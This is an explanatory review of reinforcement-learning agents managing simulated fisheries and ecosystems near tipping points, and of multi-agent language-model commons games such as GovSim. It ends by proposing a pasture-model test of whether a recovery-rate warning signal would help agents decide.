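Researchers have tested reinforcement learning on problems of this kind. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Conservation Decisions*, Lapeyrolerie, Chapman and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to set quotas in a simulated fishery without giving it the equations. Over 100 test runs, its results were indistinguishable from those of the mathematically optimal policy, and it left slightly more fish in the water. They also found that for Argentine hake, a stock that shrank between 1986 and 2014 while catches fell only slowly, the agent would have set much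 lower quotas and eventually closed the fishery, although nobody can know whether the hake would have recovered.

Lapeyrolerie and colleagues' second test included a fold. The environment started at 0.19 on an arbitrary scale, where higher is worse, and deteriorated steadily. The ecosystem collapsed at about 0.215 and recovered only if conditions improved to 0.165. The agent could pay to improve conditions, and doubling its effort in any year quadrupled the cost. The test compared the agent with a fixed rule that exactly cancelled the deterioration.

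The fixed rule, which resembles the advice never to retreat from a level that has been safe so far, failed because random shocks eventually tipped the ecosystem in most runs. The learned policy spent heavily at first to move the ecosystem away from the threshold, and overtook the fixed rule by about the 200th step. When the ecosystem tipped anyway, the agent usually spent enough to bring it back. In 3 runs out of 100, the ecosystem fell so far that the agent stopped trying because a rescue would have cost too much.

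Each year, the agent observed only the current state of the ecosystem, not its variance or recovery speed. It learned where the threshold was by practising in a simulator, where a collapse does no harm. That experience could mislead it if a real ecosystem's threshold were somewhere else. The test therefore shows that an agent can learn to keep a margin from a threshold it has met in training, which is easier than avoiding one whose position is unknown.

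Chapman, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging adaptive management and reinforcement learning for more robust decisions*, argue that early warning signals only classify whether a system is approaching a tipping point, leaving the manager to work out the quota, while reinforcement learning produces the decision directly. They concede that reinforcement learning does not readily solve the problem of continually changing conditions. Human managers have the same difficulty. The US Fish and Wildlife Service has used an adaptive method to set duck-hunting rules since 1995, updating its population models with new monitoring data, but environmental change is making the method less dependable.

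An agent could combine the signals with a learned policy, which Chapman and colleagues present as alternatives, by including the recovery rate in its observations. This might help most when the threshold differs from the one in training, because the agent could not detect the difference from the current state alone.

Later work has mostly made the simulated systems more complicated. *Using machine learning to inform harvest control rule design* (2024) applied reinforcement learning to a fish population with separate age groups, a problem that had been hard to solve with older mathematical methods. In *Modelling the Doughnut of social and planetary boundaries with frugal machine learning* (2025), an agent learned to steer a model of society and the environment into an acceptable range. It also learned to avoid barriers researchers had placed in its way, but again it could discover them during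 training.

### Language models sharing a fishery

In 2024 Piatti and colleagues introduced a different test, GovSim, in which several language-model agents share a resource they can destroy. The resource is a fishery, a pasture or a river that factories pollute. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) reports that only a small fraction of the models in the original study sustained the resource, and that most failures occurred because the models could not reason about long-term consequences.

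*Theory of Scene* (2026) describes a game in which agents harvest from a shared pool of up to 100 units for at most 12 rounds. In each round, every agent privately chooses how much to take, and what remains then doubles, up to 100. The pool collapses if it falls below 5 units. Agents see the current level and everyone's past harvests. Starting from a full pool, they can take a total of 50 units each round and the pool will refill, so the difficulty lies more in restraint and coordination than in finding a threshold.

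*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) made the fishery harder and let the agents pass binding laws written as code. Five agents each needed seven units a round, or 35 in total, and any agent that could not cover a shortfall from its savings starved. Rehm tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, in 40 runs per condition. The table shows how many runs lasted all 12 rounds with no agent starving.

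| Carrying capacity of the lake | Without laws | With laws |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 100 (sustainable catch 50) | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Falls to 65 (sustainable catch 32.5) | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Falls to 56 (sustainable catch 28) | 0% | 2.5% |

Laws seemed to help when fish were plentiful, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. In the harshest condition, the lake could not feed all five agents from the catch alone. Extended reasoning raised success there from 2.5 to 27.5 per cent, and so did starting with a shared treasury of 100 units. The treasury worked like ecological resilience because it let the group absorb a shortage without losing a member.

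The agents often proposed laws that would reduce demand by expelling a member, but when a preview named the agent who would have to leave, only 1.6 per cent of these proposals passed. Timing may also have mattered. When the first expulsion came in the opening three rounds, all 7 runs ended without starvation, compared with 1 of 6 when it came at round 6 or later. Rehm treats this as only suggestive, because groups healthy enough to act early might have survived anyway. Still, it resembles the result for shoreline restoration, and it suggests that a group of fast AI agents can use up its lead time disagreeing, much as a human committee can.

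Other recent tests also focus on cooperation. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) has a group of language-model agents draw on a shared energy supply, and calculates what a single planner could have achieved to separate avoidable collapses from unavoidable ones. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) studies how the relationships assigned to agents affect their harvests in GovSim. Both examine restraint, but neither tests whether agents can locate a hidden threshold. Uncertainty about where the threshold lies could make cooperation even harder. Hurlstone, White and Newell note in *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points* that, in theory and in experiments, uncertainty about where dangerous climate change begins hinders collective action.

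None of these studies reports giving its agents an early warning signal such as variance, AC1 or a recovery rate, or finding that an agent worked one out for itself. This is consistent with Diekert and colleagues, who write that such signals have not yet been used directly in management. The nearest case is a drone study by van Beers and colleagues, who propose AC1 as a safety monitor for machines. But they calculated it from flight data, and the drone's controller did not use it to fly.

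GovSim could not test such signals without changes. Suppose the agents take a fixed total of H units a round. The full pool is stable as long as H is below 50, and the ridge lies at 2H, where regrowth just replaces the catch. At H = 40 the ridge is at 80, and at H = 49 it is at 98, so the pool has lost nearly all its resilience. Yet in both cases, a full pool that drops to 99 by accident is full again after one round. Recovery does not slow before the threshold, so an agent watching for slowing would get no warning.

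The pasture model would make a better test. The designers could move the threshold in every run, add random shocks, and show the recovery rate to only half of the agents. If the agents who saw it stopped short of the threshold more often than the others without giving up much grazing, the recovery rate would have improved their decisions.
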